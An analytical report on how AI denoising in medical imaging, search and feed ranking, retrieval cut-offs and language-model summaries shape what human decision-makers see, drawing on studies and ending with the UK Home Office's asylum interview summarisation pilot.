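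Dose reductions may also work better when hospitals combine AI with a different scanning technique. Diagnostic Imaging's *Can AI-Powered Image Reconstruction Facilitate Lower Radiation Dosing* describes a prospective study of 80 patients that used AI reconstruction with dual-energy CT, which scans with two X-ray energies. The combination allowed a 45% lower dose for detecting liver metastases. As in the 2022 experiment, two things changed at once, so the reduction cannot be credited to the AI alone.

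In MRI, the main benefit is shorter scans. According to Radiology Business' *Deep learning slashes real-world MRI scan times*, AI reconstruction cut the average knee scan in a group of 170 patients from 9 minutes 56 seconds to 5 minutes 33 seconds. A hospital can then scan more patients, and each patient has less time to move and blur the image.

Accuracy after acceleration depends on what the radiologist is looking for. The radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope reports these results for accelerated knee MRI with AI reconstruction:

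| Injury | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Anterior cruciate ligament tear | 100% | 99% |
| Medial meniscus tear | 90% | 95% |
| Lateral meniscus tear | 76% | 97% |
| Articular cartilage defect | 85% | 88% |

Sensitivity is the share of injuries that readers found, and specificity is the share of uninjured structures that they called normal. Conventional MRI may also be worse at finding lateral meniscus tears, so the software may not be the cause of the lower figure. Even so, testing only ligaments would give a misleading impression of how reliable the scan is for the rest of the knee.

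### When another program reads the image

In the CT chain, a detection program reads the denoised image before the radiologist does, and such programs can be more sensitive to noise than people. Tsuchiya, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Application of a pulmonary nodule detection program using AI technology*, put artificial nodules in a model chest and scanned it at six dose settings. At the lowest dose, a commercial detector found none of the nodules on plain reconstructions. After AI reconstruction, it found 75% of the nodules it was designed to detect, compared with 71% and 73% after two older iterative methods. Two radiologists, who knew where the nodules were, judged 62.5% of all the nodules visible on the plain images and 87.5% on the AI images.

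The detector therefore needed some form of noise reduction, but AI worked only slightly better than the older methods. Noise was a problem partly because the detector first has to find the lungs, and it failed to do so when the noise was strong.

Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, also found that diagnostic models performed well on reconstructed images. They degraded brain MRI scans and chest X-rays by computer, reconstructed them with three kinds of network, and used the results to test diagnostic models trained on the original images. As they increased the degradation, PSNR for the brain scans fell by more than 10 decibels, but accuracy in outlining tumours varied by no more than about 3%. Average accuracy for 12 findings on chest X-rays varied by only 1%.

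This is reassuring, and it confirms that PSNR is a poor guide to diagnostic value, since a large fall can be harmless and a lesion can be lost even when PSNR barely falls. The averages conceal some variation. Accuracy for lung lesions on X-rays fell from 0.79 to 0.77, while accuracy for consolidation (a filling of the air spaces) stayed at 0.91 with one of the networks.

Reconstruction also changed how evenly the diagnostic models' errors fell across patient groups. Wohlrapp and colleagues compared error rates between groups for 36 combinations of X-ray finding and reconstruction network. The gap between men and women did not significantly shrink in any combination and significantly grew in eight. The gap between age groups grew in four and shrank in eight. Most changes were small compared with the bias already in the diagnostic models, but some reached about five percentage points in sensitivity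 or specificity. A company that tested its diagnostic model only on original images would miss these changes.

Chen and colleagues showed that the choice of denoiser can change the result for an individual nodule. They ran a commercial lung-nodule detector on normal-dose scans, on simulated scans at about 10% of that dose, and on the low-dose scans after processing with each of their seven denoisers. All the denoisers improved the numerical scores. The detector found every solid nodule in all versions of the scans, and denoising made its risk categorization of these nodules more accurate.

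None of the denoisers, however, made the risk categories more accurate for subsolid nodules, which are fainter and carry a higher overall risk of cancer. The detector found one subsolid nodule on the noisy low-dose scan but missed it after six of the seven denoisers were applied. It missed another on the noisy scan but found it after three of them were applied. Both nodules looked benign on the normal-dose scan, so these changes would probably not have harmed the patients, but a suspicious nodule could be affected in the same way.

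Detectors also differ from one another. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Evaluation of Four Deep Learning-Based CAD Systems and Manual Reading*, tested four commercial products on a model chest with conventional and iterative reconstructions. At an ultra-low dose, three lost 7 to 11 percentage points of sensitivity, while the fourth became more sensitive.

Denoising can even be harmful when the denoiser and detector are mismatched. In *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of Ischemic Core/Penumbra—Bearing NCCT Slice Classification*, Ghosal, Ghosal and Lou (2026) added noise to brain CT images and ran an existing stroke classifier on them with and without a denoiser. Average precision, which measures how well the classifier ranks images with stroke damage above the others, was between 0.69 and 0.90 without the denoiser and between 0.51 and 0.80 with it. The drop was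 greatest at the lower noise levels. Training a new denoiser and classifier together gave results that were not significantly different from training a classifier directly on noisy images.

There were only ten test patients, and nobody knows what data the original models were trained on, so the size of the effect means little. But the mechanism is plausible, because a classifier trained on one kind of image may do worse on another, even if the new images look cleaner. A hospital that updates its denoiser should therefore retest the detector that uses its output, even though the detector itself has not changed.

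### What US clearance requires

The FDA clears many imaging devices for very general indications, which are the uses the manufacturer may claim. One MRI scanner, for example, is indicated for imaging the structures and functions of the entire body. As Delfino and colleagues explain, companies support such claims with laboratory tests, overall assessments of image quality and sample clinical images. They generally do not have to show how well readers perform any particular diagnostic task, though a company may choose to show this if it wants to advertise a more specific use.

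Software that makes a diagnostic claim faces a different demand for evidence. In *Narrow vs Generative AI*, Keith Dreyer, chief science officer of the American College of Radiology's Data Science Institute, distinguishes two kinds of evidence for imaging AI. In a standalone test, a company runs its software on scans with known answers, which takes months and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. In a reader study, doctors read cases with and without the software, which takes years and costs millions. Dreyer associates reader studies with products that detect or diagnose disease, which make up about 13% of 900 AI imaging devices. The rest do triage or other non-diagnostic work.

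Dreyer complains that this system rewards companies for claiming less. In the US, triage software may move a scan up the queue but may not show its findings on the image. The same products count as diagnostic tools in other countries. The evidence required therefore depends on what a company claims its algorithm does, even when the algorithm is the same.

A new detector of liver lesions might need a study of whether it helps radiologists find more of them. The denoiser that produces the images they search could reach the market without any test of how many lesions they find. The European Commission's draft exempts denoisers for border video from the high-risk duties, so they would not need even the laboratory tests that the FDA expects for medical denoisers.

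Delfino and colleagues defend the US approach on practical grounds. Every task-based study needs experts, several readers and a reference standard, an independent way to establish the right answers. The results may apply only to the scanner settings, software version and patient information in the study, and researchers often don't know whether good performance on one task carries over to another. Repeating this work for every use of a scanner quickly becomes infeasible. The FDA also follows a principle of asking for the least burdensome evidence that is sufficient.

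This is a good argument against testing every task, but it doesn't justify testing none. Njølstad and colleagues calculated that they needed 235 lesions to check whether detection at a lower dose fell by more than five percentage points, and they obtained more than that from 44 patients. A regulator could ask for one or two studies of this size on the tasks that are hardest and matter most, such as finding small, low-contrast lesions at the lowest dose the company recommends. A bad result would warn hospitals before they reduced their doses, though a good one would not prove that the denoiser is safe for every other task.

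A denoiser's broad use increases the possible harm as well as the number of tests. A faulty denoiser can affect every diagnosis that depends on the scanner, while a faulty liver-lesion detector affects only searches for liver lesions.

Cheaper task-based tests may become available. A model observer is a program that replaces a human reader in trying to detect a known signal in many images. It measures whether a specified lesion remains detectable, which PSNR cannot do. None of the 263 brain MRI studies reviewed by Mai and colleagues used one, partly because the method requires an exact description of the lesion and its background. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) applies a deep-learning model observer to accelerated MRI. Delfino and colleagues want researchers to develop numerical measures that could substitute for clinical tests.

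Hospitals could also keep a conventional reconstruction next to the AI-denoised version of the same scan, to restore some of the warning that denoising removes. A radiologist who saw how grainy the conventional image was would have a reason to order another scan. In the lung experiment by Tsuchiya and colleagues, a plain reconstruction took 15 seconds. Delfino and colleagues say that radiologists need to know when AI has reconstructed or enhanced an image, and Dreyer would treat an AI device as low-risk only if, among other conditions, it shows an expert user the input data.

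## Search ranking and retrieval

Unlike a denoiser, a search engine leaves the originals available, but its ranking affects which ones people open. Social media companies use similar software to choose which posts people see first. When a language model answers a question from a collection of documents, retrieval software selects what the model reads, and the person who gets the answer may never see a list of results.

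### How a ranker orders items

Large search engines usually rank in two passes. A fast program cuts millions of documents to perhaps a thousand, for instance by keeping those that share words with the query. A slower model such as monoT5 then scores these candidates, and the engine sorts them by score. If the fast program drops a document, the slower model never scores it, however relevant it is.

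A social media feed has no query for a post to match. Its ranker typically estimates how likely the user is to react to each post, and adds up the estimates:

$$\text{score}=\sum_a w_a\,P(a).$$

$P(a)$ is the probability that the user takes action $a$, such as liking the post or replying to it, and $w_a$ is the weight that the company gives to that action. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.25, so it ranks above a post with a 20% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply, which scores 0.21. If replies and likes counted equally, the second post would score much higher than the first. By choosing the weights, the company influences which kinds of post do well without assessing any particular post.

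### The examination model

Order matters because people look at the top of a list more than at the rest. The simplest model of this, which *Consistent Position Bias Estimation without Online Interventions for Learning-to-Rank* (2018) sets out, treats a click as the result of two events. The user has to look at the rank $r$ where a document $d$ appears, and the document has to appeal to the user as an answer to the query $q$:

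$$P(\text{click}\mid q,d,r)=P(\text{look}\mid r)\times P(\text{appeal}\mid q,d).$$

Suppose two articles are equally good, and half of the people who look at each one click on it. If 80% of users look at the first result and 40% look at the second, then 40% of users click on the first article and 20% click on the second. If the articles swap places, their click rates swap too.

An engine that learned from raw clicks would score the top article as twice as good and keep it on top, so an order that began by chance could reinforce itself. Engineers can correct for this by dividing each click rate by the probability that users look at that rank. Here, $0.4/0.8$ and $0.2/0.4$ both equal 0.5, the true appeal of both articles. According to *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016), this correction works on average if every rank has some chance of being seen. It can't help with a document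 that nobody ever sees.

Real users are more complicated. *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) finds that the advantage of a high rank varies with the kind of information people want. People also click on high results that they would have passed over lower down, because they trust the engine. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (2022) includes this trust by giving each rank two numbers of its own:

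$$P(\text{click}\mid d,r)=\alpha_r\,P(\text{preferred}\mid d)+\beta_r.$$

If $\beta_1$ is 0.1, one user in ten will click on the top result even if no user prefers it.

For *In Google we trust* (2007), Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues tracked the eye movements of college students using Google. The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when the summaries there were less relevant than others on the page. When the team made the ranking worse for some students by reordering the results, those students examined the results more carefully but were still less successful than those who had the normal ranking. A later eye-tracking study, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, found weaker trust in Google.

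Trusting the top result is usually sensible. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* points out that most searches are for simple facts, and the correct answer to these is almost always at the top. People may carry this habit over to questions that have no single right answer.

The European Commission's draft guidelines treat ranking case documents by usefulness as more than a procedural task, but exempt a case-law search engine. The examination model applies to both. If a judge reads only the first few precedents in the search results, the engine's ranking determines which ones the judge reads, whatever the engine's intended purpose.

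### Search order and undecided voters

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson ran the best-known experiments on search order and opinions. Their 2015 paper, which Epstein (2023) reprinted in testimony to the US Senate, cites an analysis of about 300 million clicks on one search engine. The first result received 32.5% of the clicks, the second 17.6%, and all results after the first page 8.5% combined. These figures overstate the effect of position, since the top results are often also better.

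To isolate the effect of the order of search results, Epstein and Robertson asked 102 people in San Diego to choose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates for prime minister in Australia's 2010 election. Participants read short biographies, said how they would vote, spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine, and then voted again. Everyone had the same 30 results, split into five pages of six, but one group saw pages favourable to Gillard first, another saw pages favourable to Abbott first, and a control group saw a balanced order.

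In the two groups with a biased order, the number of people who chose the favoured candidate rose by 48.4%. Three quarters of these people showed no awareness of the bias. In a second experiment, the researchers disguised the bias by moving one opposing result onto the first page, and the number rose by 63.3%. In a third experiment with a stronger disguise, the groups did not differ significantly in how they voted.

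Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, argues that these percentages exaggerate the effect. Epstein and Robertson calculated what they call vote manipulation power,

$$\text{VMP}=\frac{x'-x}{x},$$

where $x$ is the number of people who chose the favoured candidate before searching and $x'$ is the number afterwards, added up over the groups. In the first experiment, Gillard's support in the group that favoured her rose from 8 to 22 of 34 people. Abbott's support in his group rose only from 23 to 24. Together that is an increase from 31 to 46, or 48.4%, but nobody who manipulates an election would favour both candidates at once.

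The groups also started unevenly, since 17 of the 34 people in the control group initially chose Gillard. Part of her gain may therefore have been an unusually low starting count returning to normal. Comparing the final votes avoids adding gains for opposing candidates. After searching, 65% of the group with the pro-Gillard order chose her, compared with 29% of the group with the pro-Abbott order. That is a large difference between groups who could open the same 30 pages, but it is imprecise because each group had only 34 people.

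The effect was much smaller when people knew the candidates. Epstein and Robertson also tested 2,150 voters in India during the 2014 national election, which had three main candidates. The VMP was 10.6%, and by Zweig's calculation the ranking shifted between 2% and 4% of all participants, depending on the candidate. Zweig traces two widely quoted figures to this experiment. The "20% or more" figure leaves out people who moved away from the candidate the ranking favoured, and the 80% figure comes from one of many demographic subgroups.

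Epstein's team has since repeated the result with other subjects. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), Epstein, Robertson and colleagues tested 3,600 people in 39 countries on Britain's 2015 election and found a rise of 39.0%. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (2024), Epstein and Li tested topics without candidates on people who had no strong opinions about them. The number of people holding the favoured view rose by 25.0% for artificial intelligence, 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for whether people are born gay.

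The same measure can correspond to quite different numbers of people:

| Experiment | People shown a biased order | Chose the favoured side, before and after | VMP | Net gain as a share of everyone shown a biased order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and Robertson, San Diego, first experiment | 68 | 31, then 46 | 48.4% | 22% |
| Epstein and Robertson, India | 2,150 | 728, then 805 | 10.6% | 3.6% |
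| Epstein and Li, artificial intelligence | 246 | 124, then 155 | 25.0% | 13% |

It is also unclear whether the order of results itself changes minds or only what people read. *This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 364 people who had mild opinions on topics such as whether zoos should exist. Each person saw ten results, five on each side. In the most biased condition, all five results for one side came first, and in the least biased, the two sides were mixed.

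Opinions changed by about the same amount in every condition, and a Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect by a factor of 8.6. Participants spread their attention over the list more than search users normally do. About 55% clicked on the first result, and about 15% clicked on each result from the sixth down. An exploratory analysis suggested that people moved towards the majority view among the pages they had examined.

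More than half of the participants had the same topic, whether obesity is a disease, so the result may not hold for every question. But it fits the examination model. A ranking probably changes opinions mainly by leaving some pages unread. If so, it effectively selects what people read, even though it deletes nothing. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model similarly influences the judge without making a false statement.

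### Field experiments on feeds

Researchers can test ranking on social media feeds over weeks of real use. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feeds of some consenting Facebook and Instagram users with feeds that showed the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary by IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University, reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not detectably change.

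For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that reordered people's feeds on X (formerly Twitter) without the company's involvement. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for partisan violence, and a post with at least four counted as hostile. The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans, and the first three days served as a baseline.

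The extension moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds, which cut their exposure to such posts by 91%. Their feelings towards the other party became 2.11 degrees warmer than a control group's on a scale from 0 to 100 (confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). It gave others extra hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds, which raised their exposure by 23%, and their feelings became 2.48 degrees colder (confidence interval 0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each measured effect equals at least three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party.

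About 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. People who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while they scrolled, but not in the survey after the experiment.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the algorithm X was using in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved several opinions in a conservative direction. Of those who switched, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed, and 40.9% had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33.4%. Party loyalty and hostility to the other party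 did not change.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who already used it. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithm changes whom people follow. It showed more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations. People who had switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists, and they would still see those activists' posts in a chronological feed. People who had chosen a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, which would explain some of the asymmetry.

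Switching off an upstream system may not reveal all of its effects. A regulator who had studied X's algorithm only this way would have found no sign of a political effect. But a ranker can change the inputs that people later choose for themselves, and those changes can remain after the ranker is switched off.

### Why laboratory effects are larger

Participants in San Diego knew almost nothing about Gillard or Abbott, so most of what they knew came from a few web pages. A Facebook user in an election year already has opinions and hears about politics from friends, television and other websites. The smaller effect in India also suggests that web pages influence people less when they have other information.

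The laboratory rankings were also extreme, since almost everything on the first page supported one side, whereas field experiments usually compare two mixed feeds. Guess and colleagues increased one kind of bad content on Facebook while reducing another, and the effects may have partly cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only exposure to hostile posts and found an effect.

Timing and the choice of question matter too. Laboratory participants vote minutes after reading, whereas field experiments often survey people days or weeks later. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in people's views on current events but none in party loyalty, which rarely changes in seven weeks.

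In some ways, many decisions in offices and courts resemble Epstein's laboratory experiments more than they resemble browsing a social media feed. An official who looks up an unfamiliar rule often has no prior opinion about it, relies on one search system, and decides the case soon afterwards. Unlike Epstein's volunteers, the official has training and a duty to check, but the small effects found in social media feeds are still weak evidence that ranking is harmless in official decisions.

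### From a question to a language model's answer

Language models often answer questions from documents, as in the policy search tool that Britain's Home Office has tested for asylum staff. A large archive may not fit into a model's input, so software has to select part of it. The usual method, retrieval-augmented generation, works as follows:

1. Software splits the documents into passages, often of a few hundred words, and turns each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
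2. When someone asks a question, the software turns it into an embedding too.
3. It scores each passage by how closely its embedding matches the question's.
4. It keeps the $n$ passages with the highest scores, sometimes after a slower model has reordered them.
5. The language model reads the question and these passages and writes an answer, usually with links to them.

A common score for a question $q$ and a passage $p$ is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

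$$\text{sim}(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two embedding vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It measures similarity of meaning, so a passage with a high score may still matter little to the answer.

The cut-off in step 4 is harsher than anything on a search page, where attention falls gradually with rank. In the terms of the examination model, even if the language model reads everything it receives,

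$$P(\text{look}\mid r)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } r\le n\\ 0 & \text{if } r>n.\end{cases}$$

Suppose a benefits officer asks whether full-time students can claim housing support. The manual's general rule is that they can't, but another chapter says young people who grew up in state care keep all their entitlements while on a course. That passage mentions neither students nor housing, so the search software ranks it ninth and gives the model only the top five. The model answers that full-time students cannot claim and links to the general rule. The officer then refuses a claim from a student who grew up in care.

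The answer agrees with every passage the model read, and its link leads to a real rule, so a reviewer who compares the answer with its sources will find no mistake. This check can catch an invented rule but not a missing exception, because the exception is not among the sources. The accurate citation may even make the answer more convincing.

Questions that depend on several passages are harder still. If an answer needs four passages and the software finds each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it finds all four about 66% of the time ($0.9^4$). In practice, unusual wording in a question may cause the software to miss several passages at once.

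Developers can raise $n$, but this costs more and gives the model more irrelevant text. If the manual is short enough, they can give the model all of it and avoid the cut-off. They can also let the model search repeatedly, so that a term in one passage suggests the next query. The model still has to decide when to stop, though, and the passages it has read may contain no hint that another one exists.

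People may check fewer search results when an answer appears above them. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* reports an experiment with 421 people in which participants clicked on an average of 4.25 results without an answer box and 3.35 with one. The search ranking was biased towards one candidate, whose votes rose by 44.1% without the box and 48.7% with it, which is not a significant difference. The results that people skipped came from this biased ranking, so reading them might not have helped.

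Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, studied the short passages that a search engine displays above its results. People tended to adopt the passage's position on a debated topic such as school uniforms. They also weighed the question the way the passage did when they made their own arguments. For example, if a passage discussed uniforms only in terms of cost, readers might argue about cost and not consider discipline.

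These effects may be larger or smaller in language models, which combine several passages and often show no results page. Developers can measure how retrieval affects answers by keeping the questions and the model the same, changing the number of passages or the embedding method, and counting how many answers change. A changed answer shows that the selection mattered, but not which version was right, so the test also needs questions for which experts have listed the relevant rules and exceptions beforehand.

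### Scrolling, searching again and asking elsewhere

Someone who uses a search engine can scroll down, try different words or consult another source. This is a reasonable argument for overseeing rankers less strictly than systems that replace the evidence, and it is strongest when people know what they are looking for. A lawyer who searches for a judgment by its case number will notice if it is missing, but one who is looking for any judgment that might help a client will have no sign that a useful one was left out.

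In *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, Guan and Cutrell (2007) also found that people searched for longer and were less likely to find the page they needed when it was low on the first page of results. The problem was worse for people seeking information than for those seeking a particular website.

The argument also holds when people read the whole list. In the experiment by Draws and colleagues, participants had to spend at least two minutes on only ten results, and the order made no measurable difference. Researchers who review all the medical literature on a question often screen every result, so the order barely affects what they find, though they can still miss a study that the database doesn't contain.

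Warnings can encourage people to look further. When Epstein and colleagues placed a banner above the results saying that the ranking favoured one candidate, the rise in votes for that candidate fell from 39.0% to 22.1%. Labels beside each result reduced it further, to 13.8%, and people spent more time on lower results. Only alternating the results between the two candidates removed the effect. Warnings also require someone to know about the bias first.

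In the same experiments, participants who noticed the bias without being warned shifted further towards the favoured candidate than those who didn't notice it. Epstein and Li suggest that people may trust computer output too much, so they could have taken the lopsided ranking as a sign that one candidate really was better.

Searching again is harder to assess, because participants in that study could not change the query. That restriction probably made the laboratory effects larger than they would be in ordinary use. But a new query goes through the same ranker, and the user must think of words that will bring up the missing results. *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024), which used sessions of three queries, notes that researchers have seldom studied how people's own biases affect a series of searches.

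A second source helps if its omissions are independent of the first's. If each source leaves out an important fact 20% of the time, two independent sources will both leave it out only 4% of the time, but two that draw on the same index will both leave it out 20% of the time. Similar sources can even make a bias worse. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to content with the same bias can produce increasingly large shifts in opinion.

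Someone reading a language model's answer often cannot scroll down to lower-ranked results. The links in the answer lead only to passages that the software selected. To find the exception for care leavers, someone would have to suspect that it existed and search the manual separately. An interface could make such exceptions easier to find by also listing the passages that ranked just below the cut-off. In the benefits example, the officer could then have seen the ninth passage.

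All these remedies are available to the person who searches, but the decision often affects someone else. The claimant who grew up in care may know about the exception but can't see what the officer searched for or which passages the model read.

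## Summaries written for human decision-makers

The benefits officer who missed the exception for care leavers could still have searched the manual again. Someone who reads a summary instead of the file has less reason to look further, because a misleading summary looks as complete as a good one.

### Four ways a summary can mislead

Suppose a man seeking asylum in Britain says that he drove for an opposition party, that two men threatened to kill him, and that he then spent four months with an aunt in another city, where nobody troubled him. Thirty pages later in the transcript, he mentions that he never left her flat. A summary might read:

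> The applicant worked as a driver for an opposition party. In March, two men threatened to kill him. He moved to another city, where he lived with an aunt for four months without further trouble.

Every sentence in the summary is true, but an official who reads it may well decide that the applicant could live safely in another part of his own country, and a claim generally fails if he could. With the missing detail, the official could conclude from the four quiet months only that nobody had found him.

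To see when an omission matters, give each fact a weight $w_i$, which is positive if the fact supports the claim and negative if it counts against it. The official grants the claim if the total reaches a threshold $t$. Leaving out fact $j$ then turns a grant into a refusal exactly when

$$\sum_i w_i \;\ge\; t \;>\; \sum_i w_i - w_j.$$

Suppose the party work counts +1, the threat +3, the quiet months −3 and the hiding +2. The total is 3, so an official with a threshold of 2 grants the claim. Without the hiding, the total is 1 and the official refuses. Leaving one line out of a summary can therefore reverse the decision, even when most of the transcript can be left out harmlessly. An average score for completeness would barely change if that line were missing, much as PSNR barely changes when an image loses a lesion.

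Omission is one of four ways in which a summary of this interview could go wrong:

| Error | What the summary might contain | What the applicant said |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Four months in another city without trouble | He hid in the flat the whole time |
| Invention | He reported the threat to the police | Nothing about the police |
| Change of emphasis | A long opening on the quiet months, with the threat in a closing clause | Both facts, but he spoke mostly about the threat |
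| Overstated generality | Party workers are safe in that city | Nobody troubled him there |

A reader can check an invented or overstated sentence against the transcript, but an omission leaves no sentence to check. A change of emphasis is hard to prove even with the transcript, because people can disagree about which facts deserve the most space.

### Errors in the text

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten language models with the scientific texts they summarised, to measure how often the summaries overgeneralised. A summary overgeneralised if, for example, it turned a result about the patients in one trial into a claim about patients in general, or turned a finding into a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did this in 26% to 73% of cases. Most models overgeneralised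 even when the instructions asked for accuracy, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with people who had summarised the same kind of research. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. An odds ratio makes the gap in rates look larger than it is. If 20% of the human summaries overgeneralised, about 55% of the models' summaries would, which is less than three times the rate.

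Emphasis is harder to measure because a summary can skew it without any sentence being wrong. To measure it, Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took the care records of 617 older people from a London council, made a second version of each with the person's gender swapped, and had language models summarise both. This gave 29,616 pairs of summaries. The records in each pair differed only in gender, so any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model.

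Summaries from Google's Gemma included more about physical and mental health problems when the person was a man, and more often understated a woman's needs. One pair of summaries described the man as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, and the woman as independent despite her limitations. A social worker who read only the woman's summary couldn't notice the difference. Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any of Rickman's measures, so a council can't judge one model's summaries by another's.

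Long interviews bring further problems. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion commissioned and published in March 2026 by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, collects several from earlier research. Language models can give too much weight to the beginning and end of a long text, so they may be especially likely to overlook a remark thirty pages in. They can misjudge which facts matter, misread ambiguous words and miss what a speaker only implies. They also tend to be less accurate about cultures that English-language texts seldom describe. Most of these problems could occur together when an applicant refers to a rape by a euphemism.

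The models in these experiments date from early 2025 or before, and current models probably invent less, but omissions may be harder to eliminate. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, mentions an October 2026 test of four chatbots on health questions, in which the errors had gone but the omissions remained. The test was informal and looked at answers, so it is weak evidence about summaries, but the pattern is plausible. A developer can train a model not to state anything its source doesn't support, but which facts a summary should keep depends on the decision it is for, as Sparck Jones argued long before language models existed.

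### From a changed text to a changed decision

A flawed summary does harm only if someone acts differently because of it. Neither Peters and Chin-Yee nor Rickman tested whether people do, but Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) did in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*. They first compared the models' summaries with the original texts and found that the summaries changed the framing, for instance from negative to positive, in about 26% of cases.

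In one experiment, 70 people read either original product reviews or models' summaries of them. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for readers of the originals.

That is a big difference, but participants only said whether they would buy a headset, without spending any money, and we can't tell from the experiment which group chose better. The effect should be smaller for an asylum official, who has training and a legal duty to consider all the evidence, though it could be larger if the official also has a queue of cases and a target to meet.

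In a direct test, trained officials would decide the same closed cases using the transcript, the summary or both, and some of the summaries would have known omissions. The British government has run a pilot with some of these features.

### The Home Office pilot

The Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims in Britain, interviews each applicant in a language the applicant understands. Staff usually record and transcribe the interview, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The official who decides the claim may not have been at the interview. However, in a 2025 survey of 252 officials by the borders inspectorate, reported in *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026), 73% said their unit always or often had the interviewer decide the claim.

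The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to turn the transcript into a short document, the kind of neutral summary that the European Commission's draft would exempt. The Home Office tested the tool for two eight-week periods in 2024, according to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). In the first period, 60 officials used the tool and 15 did not. In the second, 45 did and 15 did not. All worked in two offices that happened to be available.

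Participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Those with the tool reported reviewing transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster, which implies a drop from about 72 minutes to 49. Some said they saved little time because the summary did not show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple.

Specialists read every summary before anyone used it and withheld the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Officials decided those cases as usual, without a summary. This protected the applicants but removed the cases that would have shown what officials do with a bad summary. The pilot's other findings apply to summaries that a specialist had approved.

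Even so, 23% of users were not fully confident in what they read. The survey after the first phase had 26 responses, so 23% is probably six people. Only 42% thought the summary gave them the right amount of information, though 77% said it helped them understand the case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using it.

The Home Office used Calibre, its system for recording errors in casework, to assess the quality of a sample of decisions. A similar share passed in both groups, and reviewers attributed none of the failures to the summary tool. The legal opinion from Open Rights Group objects that this only compares how often the two groups reached the same outcome. That is probably a misreading, because Calibre scores how well an official considered a case.

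The comparison has a different weakness, its small size. The evaluation does not give the sample size, but even a review of all 429 logged cases would have had a margin of error of about 11 percentage points if roughly half of decisions pass, which is a realistic assumption. *An inspection of asylum casework* counted 54% of decisions as satisfactory in the year to October 2025, while the Home Office's own figure was 62%. Senior staff who checked the scorers' assessments of decisions found only 38% of them satisfactory. This much error could easily have hidden a moderate harm or benefit from the tool.

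The Home Office also interviewed 11 users, none of whom felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. People can report advice they remember following, but officials who never learned a fact can't report how its omission affected them. Similarly, most of the San Diego voters whose preferences Epstein and Robertson shifted with a biased ranking were unaware of the bias.

### Since the rollout

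The Home Office evaluation recommended fixing the tool's limitations before a full rollout and monitoring its accuracy closely afterwards. A few days before the launch, an MP asked how the ministry would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries away from caseworkers. Alex Norris, then the minister responsible for asylum, replied on 28 April 2026 that the tool had become operational the day before. His reply (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*) describes no check on summaries before use. The safeguards he describes are the requirement that officials read all the evidence before deciding, and routine quality checks and feedback.

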